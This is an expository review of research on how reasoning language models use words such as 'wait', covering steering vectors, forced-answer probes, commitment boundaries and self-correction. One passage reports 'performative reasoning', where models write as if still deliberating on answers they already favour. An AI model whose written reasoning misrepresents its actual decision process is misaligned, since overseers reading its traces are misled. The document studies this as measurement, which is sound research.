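Three of these four features come from the group that lowers the probability of "wait". With some of them applied at a slightly lower strength, the model still opened with "Wait", so a feature can make the word less likely while promoting the behaviour that readers associate with it. Many features in the other group only produced strings such as "WaitWait" when strengthened, and removed the word when weakened. They seem to control the word itself rather than any particular kind of reasoning.

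Troitskii and colleagues also changed the style of the model's reasoning by steering it with each of the four features on 100 mathematics problems. The model had solved 81 of them without steering. Steering with the three features that lower the probability of "wait" lengthened the median response by 21 to 39 percent but left accuracy at 79 to 84 percent. Steering with the fourth, which raises that probability, lengthened responses by 45 percent and reduced accuracy to 61 percent.

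A feature labeled a "backtracking feature" may respond to a word and not to the reasoning around it. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this for sparse autoencoders, the method from which crosscoders derive, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). When they inserted a few tokens associated with the features into text without reasoning, 45 to 90 percent of the supposed reasoning features became active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Steering is better evidence than activity alone because it changes what the model writes, but Troitskii and colleagues' steering examples all continue one trace from one model.

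### Steering towards backtracking and uncertainty

Researchers can also start by identifying behaviours in a trace instead of searching for marker words. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had three distilled R1 models solve 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. They then used GPT-4o to divide the traces into passages and label each by behaviour, such as deduction, testing an example, stating uncertainty or backtracking.

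For each behaviour, Venhoff and colleagues computed a steering vector by averaging the activations over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracting the average over all the traces. If activations consisted of only two numbers, and backtracking passages averaged (3, 1) while all the traces averaged (1, 1), the steering vector for backtracking would be (2, 0). They chose the layer at which adding the vector most changed the model's predictions, avoiding early layers where the vectors mainly reflected particular words.

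On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made all three models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The uncertainty vector had the same effect on how often they expressed uncertainty. The two vectors have a moderate positive cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Backtracking and expressing uncertainty therefore overlap inside the model but are not the same. The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4o, and Venhoff and colleagues found that some of its labels were wrong.

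Their labelled examples show that single words match these behaviours poorly, so a marker count would add different behaviours together. In a riddle about something with cities but no houses, GPT-4o labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking, "Maybe it's a dry riverbed" as testing an example, and "That might be a stretch" as uncertainty. In a problem about drawing cards, it labelled "maybe I should start by recalling how combinations work" as deduction.

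### A direction that exists before reasoning training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of the backtracking vector. They collected traces from the same distilled Llama model on 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the model backtracked. They then ran these traces through both the distilled model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated a steering vector from each model's activations at layer 10. They used the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself, which suggests that the relevant state arises before the model writes "wait".

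The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. Either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already has a direction that distinguishes the text just before backtracking when it processes a trace it didn't write, but only the reasoning model uses that direction to backtrack. This fits Kou and colleagues' finding that models mostly learn "wait" from text containing reasoning traces, since a model could learn from such text to respond to a state it already had.

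Entropy patterns also largely predate reasoning training. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen3-14B base model by reinforcement learning and compared the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy before and after. At the end of training, the overlap was still 86.7 percent, while chance would give 20 percent. Hu and colleagues surveyed a wider group of studies and concluded that base models already have the abilities needed for reasoning and that training teaches them when to use them. Ward and colleagues' result is narrower, because they never got the base model to backtrack. They suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently.

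Ward and colleagues checked which words the vector promotes directly and found no marked preference for "wait" or "but", so it does not work simply by making "wait" more likely as an output. Vectors from later layers did promote these words but were less effective for steering. The vector's direction is also active in much of the trace where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues therefore think the direction is one of several internal cues for backtracking.

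One of their control experiments suggests that "wait" can also be a general reaction to disturbance. When they added random noise to the activations, the model wrote "wait" noticeably more often, and its text stayed coherent. The increase was smaller than with the backtracking vector. They did not investigate this further.

Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering mainly by counting words, so some of the increase may not be backtracking. GPT-4o classed 63 percent of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but 48 percent at the highest strength in this comparison. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences themselves, they classed about 83 percent of those containing the word as backtracking. Their figure was higher partly because GPT-4o had labelled some real backtracking as uncertainty.

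### Several states behind one word

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that "wait" is common both before and after a model settles on its answer. To separate the two uses, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, used forced answering at successive points in a trace to find the largest jump in the probability of the correct answer. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall". A "rethink" often reopens the reasoning ("Wait, but actually"), while a "recall" tends to introduce a check of an answer the model already favours. The labels depend only on position, so they don't establish what any single "wait" did.

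Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B and s1.1-32B, two models with the same Qwen2.5-32B base. DeepSeek trained R1-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B was trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" as R1-32B, and after it the two wrote about the same number. But a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer.

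A marker count adds these uses together. If E_s(y) is the number of markers in trace y that come from internal state s, the count is

E(y) = Σ E_s(y), summed over the states s.

Suppose one trace contains eight "waits" before the model settles on an answer and two afterwards, and another contains two before and eight afterwards. Both have a count of ten, but the first has four times as many written while the answer was still open. Counting "maybe" and "alternatively" as well mixes more internal states into the total without separating them.

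Researchers could weight each word by the share of its uses that come from real doubt about the answer, but weights estimated on one model may not suit another. R1-32B and s1.1-32B, for example, use "wait" differently despite sharing a base model. The same weights also wouldn't suit every part of a trace, because "wait" is less likely to express doubt about the answer once the model has settled on one. Within one model, a change in the total is easier to interpret if researchers count markers before and after that point separately.

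## The argument that expressed doubt helps a model recover from errors

A model's internal states before it writes a marker don't show whether writing it helps. Kim and colleagues argue in their paper on epistemic verbalization that it does. They say that when a model makes a mistake, often nothing in its text indicates the mistake, and expressing doubt gives the model another way to recover. They support this with counts of corrections in traces and a proof that even occasional doubt is enough for recovery.

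### Reasoning as self-conditioning

The theory covers a model that works alone, without a search engine, a calculator or any other outside source. The model starts from the problem, x, and adds tokens a_1, a_2 and so on. Its state after t tokens is all the text so far:

s_t = (x, a_1, …, a_t).

In each state, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer Y. The entropy of these probabilities, H(Y | s_t), measures how undecided the model is about the answer, whereas token entropy concerns only the next token. The information gain of a step is the drop in answer entropy:

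Δ_t = H(Y | s_(t−1)) − H(Y | s_t).

A step that narrows four equally likely answers to two gains 1 bit of information. Kim and colleagues call this process self-conditioning because the model's probabilities depend on text it has already written.

Most of that text consists of calculations, substitutions and other routine steps that carry out the solution. These steps help while the model is on a correct path. But after an early misreading, each step can follow from the previous one and still take the model further from the correct answer. No contradiction appears, so nothing prompts the model to check its earlier steps. Kim and colleagues call this silent divergence and consider it the main way standard models fail.

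The evidence comes from models without reasoning training, which wrote 4,800 responses each to mathematics problems. GPT-5 checked the wrong responses for "reasoning collapse" and found it in 58.4 percent of 9,644 from five Qwen models. The term covered repetition, loops, changes of topic, invented facts and incoherence, some of which can occur even after a model notices an error. In one example, Qwen3-8B-Base had to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. It tried a cube, noticed that the volume would be 27 instead of 23, and then kept returning to the same algebraic identity until at least step 244. The figures show that these models often get stuck, but not that unnoticed errors are the usual cause.

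### Reactive and proactive correction

A correction is reactive if the text already contains an explicit sign of error, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive if the model questions an earlier step without such a sign. For example, a model that calculates a probability of 1.2 and goes back is correcting itself reactively. If it instead gets 3/10, a possible probability, and writes "Wait, maybe I missed the blue pair", the correction is proactive.

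Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to find successful corrections and classify what had prompted each one. They derived their word list from some of these corrections.

| Model | Responses with a successful correction | Proactive share |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard models | 10 to 44 each | 0 to 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 755 | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 622 | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 731 | 35.0% |
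| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 680 | 30.7% |

In the standard models, successful corrections of either kind occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the 4,800 responses. In the reasoning models, 22 to 35 percent of the corrections were proactive. Kim and colleagues conclude that proactive correction is largely absent from standard models and appears with reasoning training.

In the table, each reasoning model made at least 471 reactive corrections, while no standard model made more than 35. If the groups wrote similar numbers of responses, reasoning models are also far better at recovering from obvious errors, which the theory of silent divergence doesn't explain. The highest proactive share among the standard models, nine of 44 corrections, is close to that of Qwen3-14B.

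The counts also exclude every response with a wrong final answer, so they cannot show how often a proactive doubt led a model away from a correct path.

### The proposition and its proof

Let Z_t stand for the model's internal assessment of how reliable its reasoning is, which Kim and colleagues believe can guide later steps only once it appears in the text. They make two assumptions:

- **Ordinary steps:** on a wrong path, these supply a substantial amount of information about Y only where an overt error appears.
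- **Markers:** whenever the answer entropy is above a threshold η, writing an epistemic marker lowers it by at least δ, whether or not an overt error has appeared.

Suppose that the model writes a marker with a probability of at least ρ at every step where the entropy is above η. Let τ be the number of steps until the entropy reaches η or less, let H0 be the entropy at the start, and let E[ ] denote an average. The proposition gives an upper limit on the average number of steps:

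E[τ] ≤ (E[H0] − η)/(ρδ).

If positive values of ρ and δ exist for every η, however small, the average entropy approaches zero. The probability of an overt error does not appear in the formula, so the result holds even if errors never surface. The proof has three steps:

1. While the entropy is above η, a marker appears with a probability of at least ρ and lowers the entropy by at least δ. No other token raises it. The average drop per step is therefore at least ρδ.
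2. The drops up to step τ add up to H0 − H_τ, where H_τ is the entropy at that step. On average, this total is at least ρδ × E[τ].
3. Kim and colleagues take the average total drop to be at most E[H0] − η. Dividing by ρδ gives the limit.

The proof doesn't use the assumption about ordinary steps, which serves only to explain why a model that expresses no doubt gets stuck.

As an example, take a model that starts with four equally likely answers, so that H0 is 2 bits, and let η = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.014. The value of δ is invented, but ρ is realistic. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) counted the ten words on Kim and colleagues' longer list in correct responses from models trained by two methods, and found 12.1 and 16.4 per 1,000 tokens. The limit is then

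(2 − 0.1)/(0.014 × 0.1) ≈ 1,357 steps.

The model needs 19 markers that each remove 0.1 bits. At 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, it has to write about 1,357 tokens to produce them.

The last step of the proof is wrong because the entropy can end below η, which makes the total drop larger than H0 − η, not smaller. For example, if a model starts at 0.15 bits and a single marker takes it to 0.05, the average wait for that marker is 1/0.014, or about 71 tokens, but the formula gives an upper limit of 36. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the correct limit for a process that can overshoot its target, which here is (E[H0] − E[H_τ])/(ρδ). Since entropy cannot be negative, this is at most E[H0]/(ρδ), or about 1,429 steps in the main example, so the proof's conclusion still holds with a different limit.

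### Whether a marker reduces uncertainty

The more serious problem is that the proof assumes what it is meant to show, which is that expressing doubt helps. If the word "therefore" lowered the answer entropy by δ every time, the same proof would show that an occasional "therefore" is enough. The proof only calculates how quickly doubt would help under this assumption, so the case for the theory depends on evidence that markers of doubt do lower the entropy.

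Kim and colleagues offer some evidence for the assumption that expressed doubt helps a model recover from errors. Inserting a short expression of doubt into failed attempts corrected about 15 percent of them. They also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with a version fine-tuned on traces rich in doubt, using Qian and colleagues' estimate of mutual information on the box problem. In the fine-tuned model, the estimate stayed high around phrases such as "Wait, let me check", and the model reached the correct answer. In the base model, the estimate fell almost to zero. But this comparison covers only one problem, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the expression of doubt. Kim and colleagues also found that a "hmm" with no evaluation attached did not raise the estimate, so the assumption fails if it covers every listed word.

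The proof would still hold under the weaker assumption that markers lower the entropy by δ on average, in which case many markers could be useless.

The proof also requires that no step raises the entropy. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, tested how often this is true. After each reasoning step, Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete the solution five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers. The entropy never rose noticeably in 68.1 percent of traces on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and in 27.0 percent on the harder MATH-500. Some of the rises must be due to chance, given only five samples, but they were related to errors. On MATH-500, accuracy was 63.7 percent for traces without a rise and 30.4 percent for traces with one.

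The proof can still hold if the entropy sometimes rises, as long as it falls on average. In the worked example, however, those rises can only be small. Markers remove 1.4 bits per 1,000 tokens, so if the other 986 tokens add more than that in total, the entropy rises overall.

Some of these rises in entropy may be desirable. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the correct one 0.05. Its entropy is about 0.29 bits. If expressed doubt makes the two equally likely, the entropy rises to 1 bit, although the model is now much closer to recovering. If the probabilities are then reversed, the entropy returns to 0.29 bits, so the recovery produces no net change in entropy.

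A model on a wrong path may be confident and so have little doubt to express. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) studied five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and found less epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge, in incorrect traces than in correct ones. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that models often reason at length and arrive at the same wrong answer they give without reasoning.

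### Certainty and correctness

The entropy of the model's eventual answer reaches zero in every trace that ends with an answer, including a wrong one. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that a fall in answer entropy need not make the correct answer more probable. They also measured how answer entropy correlates, along each trace, with the surprisal of the correct answer (−log p), which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as answer entropy falls.

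For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the correlation averaged 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on harder algebra problems from MATH, where the correct answer tended to become less probable as the model grew more certain. The larger, instruction-trained Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.73 on the same algebra problems. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute the failures on MATH to problems that exceed a model's ability.

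The best fix is to replace the entropy in the proposition with the surprisal of the correct answer. In the example above, the doubt raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.5, which lowers its surprisal from 4.3 bits to 1, so it counts as progress. This is probably closer to what Kim and colleagues intend, since they describe silent divergence as a drift away from the correct answer. But the revised proposition requires assuming that doubt makes the correct answer more probable, which is an even stronger claim.

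### Where the information could come from

The model computes its internal assessment from the text so far. In Shannon's theory of information, processing a message cannot add information about anything outside it. If Y is the correct answer, the assessment therefore adds nothing to the text, and

I(Y; Z_t | s_(t−1)) = 0,

although Kim and colleagues say that this quantity may be positive. They describe the process as "self-Bayesian reasoning", but an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have no reason to change its mind without new evidence. Even with new evidence it could not predict which way it would change its mind, a property that *Martingale Score* (2025) uses to test the reasoning of language models.

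The gain must therefore be computational. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. If information means what a reader with limited resources can extract, computation can create it. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes processing more cautiously, as making existing information more usable. For instance, the number 391 determines its factors, 17 and 23, but a model may need several lines to find them. Expressing doubt could help by leading the model to do a calculation it would otherwise skip.

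This version of the theory is more plausible, but it weakens the proof. In Shannon's theory, extra text cannot raise the entropy on average, but it can mislead a reader with limited resources, so the condition that no step raises the entropy needs separate evidence.

Doubt can bring in new information if it leads the model to an outside source. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model to write a special marker when its reasoning seems unreliable, which can prompt a search for relevant documents. Kim and colleagues expect doubt to have this role in models with tools, but they also expect such models to depend less on doubt, because a search result or a failed program can reveal an error the model never suspected.

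In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each layer can use attention to read the activations that the layer below computed for earlier tokens. An unexpressed assessment, such as a doubt, can therefore influence later tokens, and Kim and colleagues' claim that it cannot is also wrong for transformers. Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector is consistent with such influence, since it came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

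Expressing doubt may make a model's assessment more useful, although the assessment can also have an effect without being expressed. Activations pass only upwards through the layers, so if an assessment forms in layer 25 of a 32-layer model, later tokens can use it only in the last seven layers. A written "wait" enters at the first layer and passes through all 32, so the model can do more with it.

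### When a noisy alarm helps

Proactive doubt is usually mistaken. Kim and colleagues took 80 responses from each of the four reasoning models, all containing at least one such doubt, and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning up to that doubt was wrong. Precision, the share of doubts that were justified, was 37.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 23.9 percent for the 32B version, 20.5 percent for Qwen3-8B and 15.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The average was 24.4 percent, so about three in four doubts questioned correct reasoning.

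Low precision doesn't mean that doubt is unrelated to error. If a share q of the steps is wrong, and the model expresses doubt after a share h of the wrong steps and a share f of the correct ones, then

precision = qh / (qh + (1 − q)f).

Kou and colleagues planted errors in OLMo-3's solutions and measured how often the model wrote "wait". At the rates they found, the precision of "wait" as a sign of error is 24 percent if one step in ten is wrong but 74 percent if half are. The larger models in Kim and colleagues' sample may have had lower precision simply because they were on a wrong path less often.

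Kou and colleagues therefore use d′ = z(h) − z(f), which doesn't depend on q. Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and d′ is zero when the word is equally common after correct and wrong steps. Reinforcement learning raised d′ for "wait" from 0.77 to 1.29. It also raised the share of correct steps followed by the word from 19.9 to 25.4 percent.

Kim and colleagues defend imprecise doubt on the ground that a noisy alarm is more useful than a precise one that never sounds. That depends on what happens after a false alarm. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a rule for any step that revises answers. If a share p of the answers is correct beforehand, and the step corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share γ of the correct ones, accuracy rises only if

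c > γ × p/(1 − p).

At a precision of 24.4 percent, p is 0.756, so for doubt to improve accuracy, the correction rate must be more than 3.1 times the rate at which the model abandons correct reasoning. Of 1,000 doubts, 244 would fall on wrong chains and 756 on correct ones. If doubt led the model to correct 15 percent of the wrong chains and abandon 3 percent of the correct ones, it would gain about 37 correct answers and lose about 23. If it abandoned 5 percent, it would lose about 38 and end up with slightly fewer correct answers than without doubt.

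The danger of spoiling correct answers is greatest when a model is already accurate. Reitich reanalyses an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review corrected at most nine and must have spoiled between 8 and 17. When the procedure left correct answers alone, the number correct rose to 195.

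Reasoning models seem to do better when they check their work unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared the first and final answers in eight models' traces on five mathematics benchmarks. The text between the two answers raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points but took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens. When these models doubt a correct answer, the main harm is therefore the extra text rather than the loss of that answer. The comparison leaves out doubts that arise before the first answer, which may be more useful.

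Even when doubt helps on balance, repeating it may not lead to the correct answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if a model corrects wrong answers at a rate c and abandons correct ones at a rate γ, and both rates stay the same in every round, its accuracy approaches c/(c + γ). If c is 15 percent and γ is 3 percent, the limit is 83 percent. The limit is 100 percent only if the model never abandons a correct answer.

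## Whether the model's answer changes when it says it is reconsidering

Expressing doubt can help a model correct a wrong answer only if the answer then changes. To find out whether it does, researchers estimate the model's current answer at many points in a trace and compare where that answer changes with where the model says it is reconsidering.

### Reading an answer from an unfinished trace

Forced answering takes four steps:

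1. Divide the trace into n steps, usually sentences or paragraphs.
2. Keep the first i steps, delete the rest, and add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening of an answer, such as "The final answer is".
3. Record the answer the model gives, or the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
4. Repeat for every i from 0, which gives the answer without any reasoning, to n.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call the resulting sequence an answer trajectory and count a switch wherever two neighbouring answers differ. If the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are B, B, C, B, B, D, D, D, there are three switches, but C lasts only one step. Datta and colleagues found about three such brief flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions. They treat these flips as noise and accept a new answer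 only after it has held for k steps in a row. With k = 2, the example has a single switch, from B to D. Without such a rule, a chance flip next to a "wait" could be mistaken for a revision.

Under this method, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries across four kinds of task, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last switch. The 32 percent average includes tasks that involve choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the traces had no switch.

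A probe can instead predict the answer from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of reasoning models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They trained probes on random opening portions of the traces to predict the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. The probes used attention, which means they learned how much weight to give each token's activations when combining them. The best one for DeepSeek-R1 identified the eventual choice 88 percent of the time on new questions, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time did so 32 percent of the time, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

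Forced answering makes the model commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. A probe doesn't alter the trace, but it may combine clues that the model itself isn't using. Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a probe on random labels, and that probe performed at chance. This control is weak, because no probe could learn from random labels how to answer new questions.

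### Reconsideration in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested the models on general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They used probes and forced answering, and also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each unfinished trace and predict the model's choice from the text alone.

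On MMLU, the probes and forced answers often matched the model's final answer from the start, well before Gemini could infer it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for R1. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer it already strongly favours. They instructed Gemini to abstain rather than guess too early, which probably makes the gap look somewhat larger.

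They then asked whether models also say they are reconsidering when their answer is never in doubt. They classed a trace as highly confident if the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90 percent throughout. They separately used Gemini to label inflection points, which are paragraphs where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. The table gives the results for MMLU.

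| Model | Highly confident traces | Inflection points per step in these | Inflection points per step in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflection points are about twice as frequent in the less confident traces. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes a much stronger claim, that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. If R1's confident traces were as long as the others, they would contain about 24 percent of its inflection points (215 × 0.020 = 4.3, against 307 × 0.045 = 13.8). The true share may be lower, since confident traces are probably shorter. The less confident group is also broader than the abstract implies, because it includes any trace where the probe's confidence dips to 89 percent even once.

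These figures come from Gemini's judgments, not from marker counts. The prompt gave "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm" as cues but told Gemini to flag only "genuine course changes". A word count would include many routine uses that Gemini did not flag, so it might separate confident from unconfident traces less well. Question difficulty could also explain part of the difference, since a hard question can both lower a model's confidence and give it more to reconsider.

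Boppana and colleagues tested the timing by looking for probe shifts, which they defined as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. They compared the ten steps after a shift with other stretches of ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, but shifts were no more common after a reconsideration. R1 showed neither pattern on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59 percent of shifts and appeared in 35 percent of the other stretches. On GPQA-Diamond, its reconsiderations were less common after a shift. The results changed substantially with the length of the stretches and the threshold for a shift.

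Two of R1's traces illustrate the range. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 percent. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction changed together.

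### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* locates the point at which an answer settles by forcing an answer after every sentence. If p_i is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the gain from that sentence is

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1),

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain. For example, if the confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.93 after the five sentences of a trace, the boundary is the third sentence, with a gain of 0.60. Real traces can be almost as abrupt. For the smaller model gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

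Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

The same method shows what the model considers before the boundary. The researchers counted a forced answer as an intermediate guess if it differed from the final one and the model's confidence in it was more than halfway from its starting level to its final level. In the example, that threshold is 0.565. Of 4,366 traces by gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics problems, 41 percent contained at least one such guess. Without the threshold, the figure was 89 percent, so the amount of search that forced answering detects depends heavily on the threshold. The confident guesses don't look random, though, because for a typical pair of traces on the same problem, 71 percent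 of the guesses in either trace appeared in both.

Markers opened sentences at about the same rate before and after the boundary. In Qwen3-14B, for instance, about 12 percent of sentences on each side began with "but". If the rate is the same throughout, the share of markers after the boundary equals the share of text after it, which would be about four in five for Gemma and between a third and a little over half for gpt-oss-20b.

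To test whether the later text matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by up to 5 in either direction and forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after it, the answer stayed the same in 95 percent. When they changed 50 percent, the figures were 27 percent for changes before the boundary and 72 percent for changes after it.

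The two conditions differ in more than the position of the errors. For the "before" runs, the researchers deleted everything after the boundary, which removed any later check that might have exposed the errors. For the "after" runs, they left the text up to the boundary intact, and that text was already enough to produce the answer. Keeping the full trace in both conditions would have been a fairer comparison. Still, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong, so that part of the trace does affect the answer.

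The choice of traces also affects the result. The researchers dropped every trace where the model already answered correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. It also removed most traces that end in a wrong answer, including any in which the model abandoned the right answer after a late doubt.

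### When a settled answer is not final

A reader can locate the commitment boundary only after the trace ends, because finding the largest gain requires the whole trace. While the model is still writing, the reader has to judge whether an answer has settled without knowing what comes next.

*VERS* (2026) ran a test of this kind, forcing an answer after each paragraph and treating the answer as settled once four in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. Returning that answer immediately gave 39.5 percent accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model finish. When the model stopped reasoning at the same point but wrote out its answer normally, accuracy was 49.4 percent, only 3.9 points lower than letting it finish. Most of the loss therefore came from making the model answer at once, which suggests that a forced answer can misrepresent what the model would conclude from the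 same reasoning.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment, counting a model as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. By this definition, models mostly committed near the end of the trace, even though they could often give the correct answer at the start. The paper distinguishes information that a test can extract from an answer on which the model has settled.

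Outside question answering, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents choosing moves such as "right" or "down". At the median, they committed to a move with 50.6 percent of the trace still to come. But they committed before first mentioning a move as a possible choice in only 37 percent of decisions. So the text doesn't always lag behind the decision, and a model may name an option while it is still undecided.

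### Reflection after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang and colleagues compare models' first and final answers, using only the answers that the models write down. They collected 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model located every candidate answer, and human reviewers judged that it had extracted about 94 percent of a sample of 426 correctly. Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

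More than 90 percent of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2 percent were corrective. These shares make reflection look almost useless, partly because most first answers were already correct and couldn't be corrected. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection repaired, after subtracting the correct ones it spoiled:

net repair = (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (100 − first accuracy).

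The table applies this formula to the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
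| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

Both descriptions can be true, as the results for Qwen3-8B show. It wrote about 5.4 candidate answers per trace, or 4.4 after the first, so 100 traces contain about 440 reflections. A net gain of 3.5 correct answers is 0.8 percent of those reflections but 19 percent of the wrong first answers. Reflection doesn't always help, though. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B fell from 92.8 to 90.7 percent between its first and final answers.

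*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same repetition in three 32-billion-parameter models, on science and general-knowledge questions as well as mathematics. Between 84 and 89 percent of traces proposed only one distinct answer, although the models stated it about five to nine times. A word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" directly followed at least half of the non-final proposals, but only about 2 percent of the final ones. Such a word right after a proposed answer is therefore a very good sign that the model will continue, but a poor sign that its answer will change.

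Cheng and colleagues' definition of a proposal leaves out tentative guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X", so they probably undercount the alternatives a model considers. Much of the checking also takes place before the first answer, so Kang and colleagues' comparison leaves it out. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the function of each step in 1,260 traces and found an average of 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, against 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original was correct 64 percent of the time and the replacement 84 percent. Many corrections were therefore unnecessary, but on balance they improved the reasoning before any answer appeared.

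### Uncertain traces and moments of revision

These studies address two different questions. The first is whether a model reconsiders more often in traces where it is uncertain, and the second is whether its answer changes at the point where it reconsiders. Boppana and colleagues' confident and unconfident traces bear on the first question, while their ten-step windows and the commitment boundary bear on the second.

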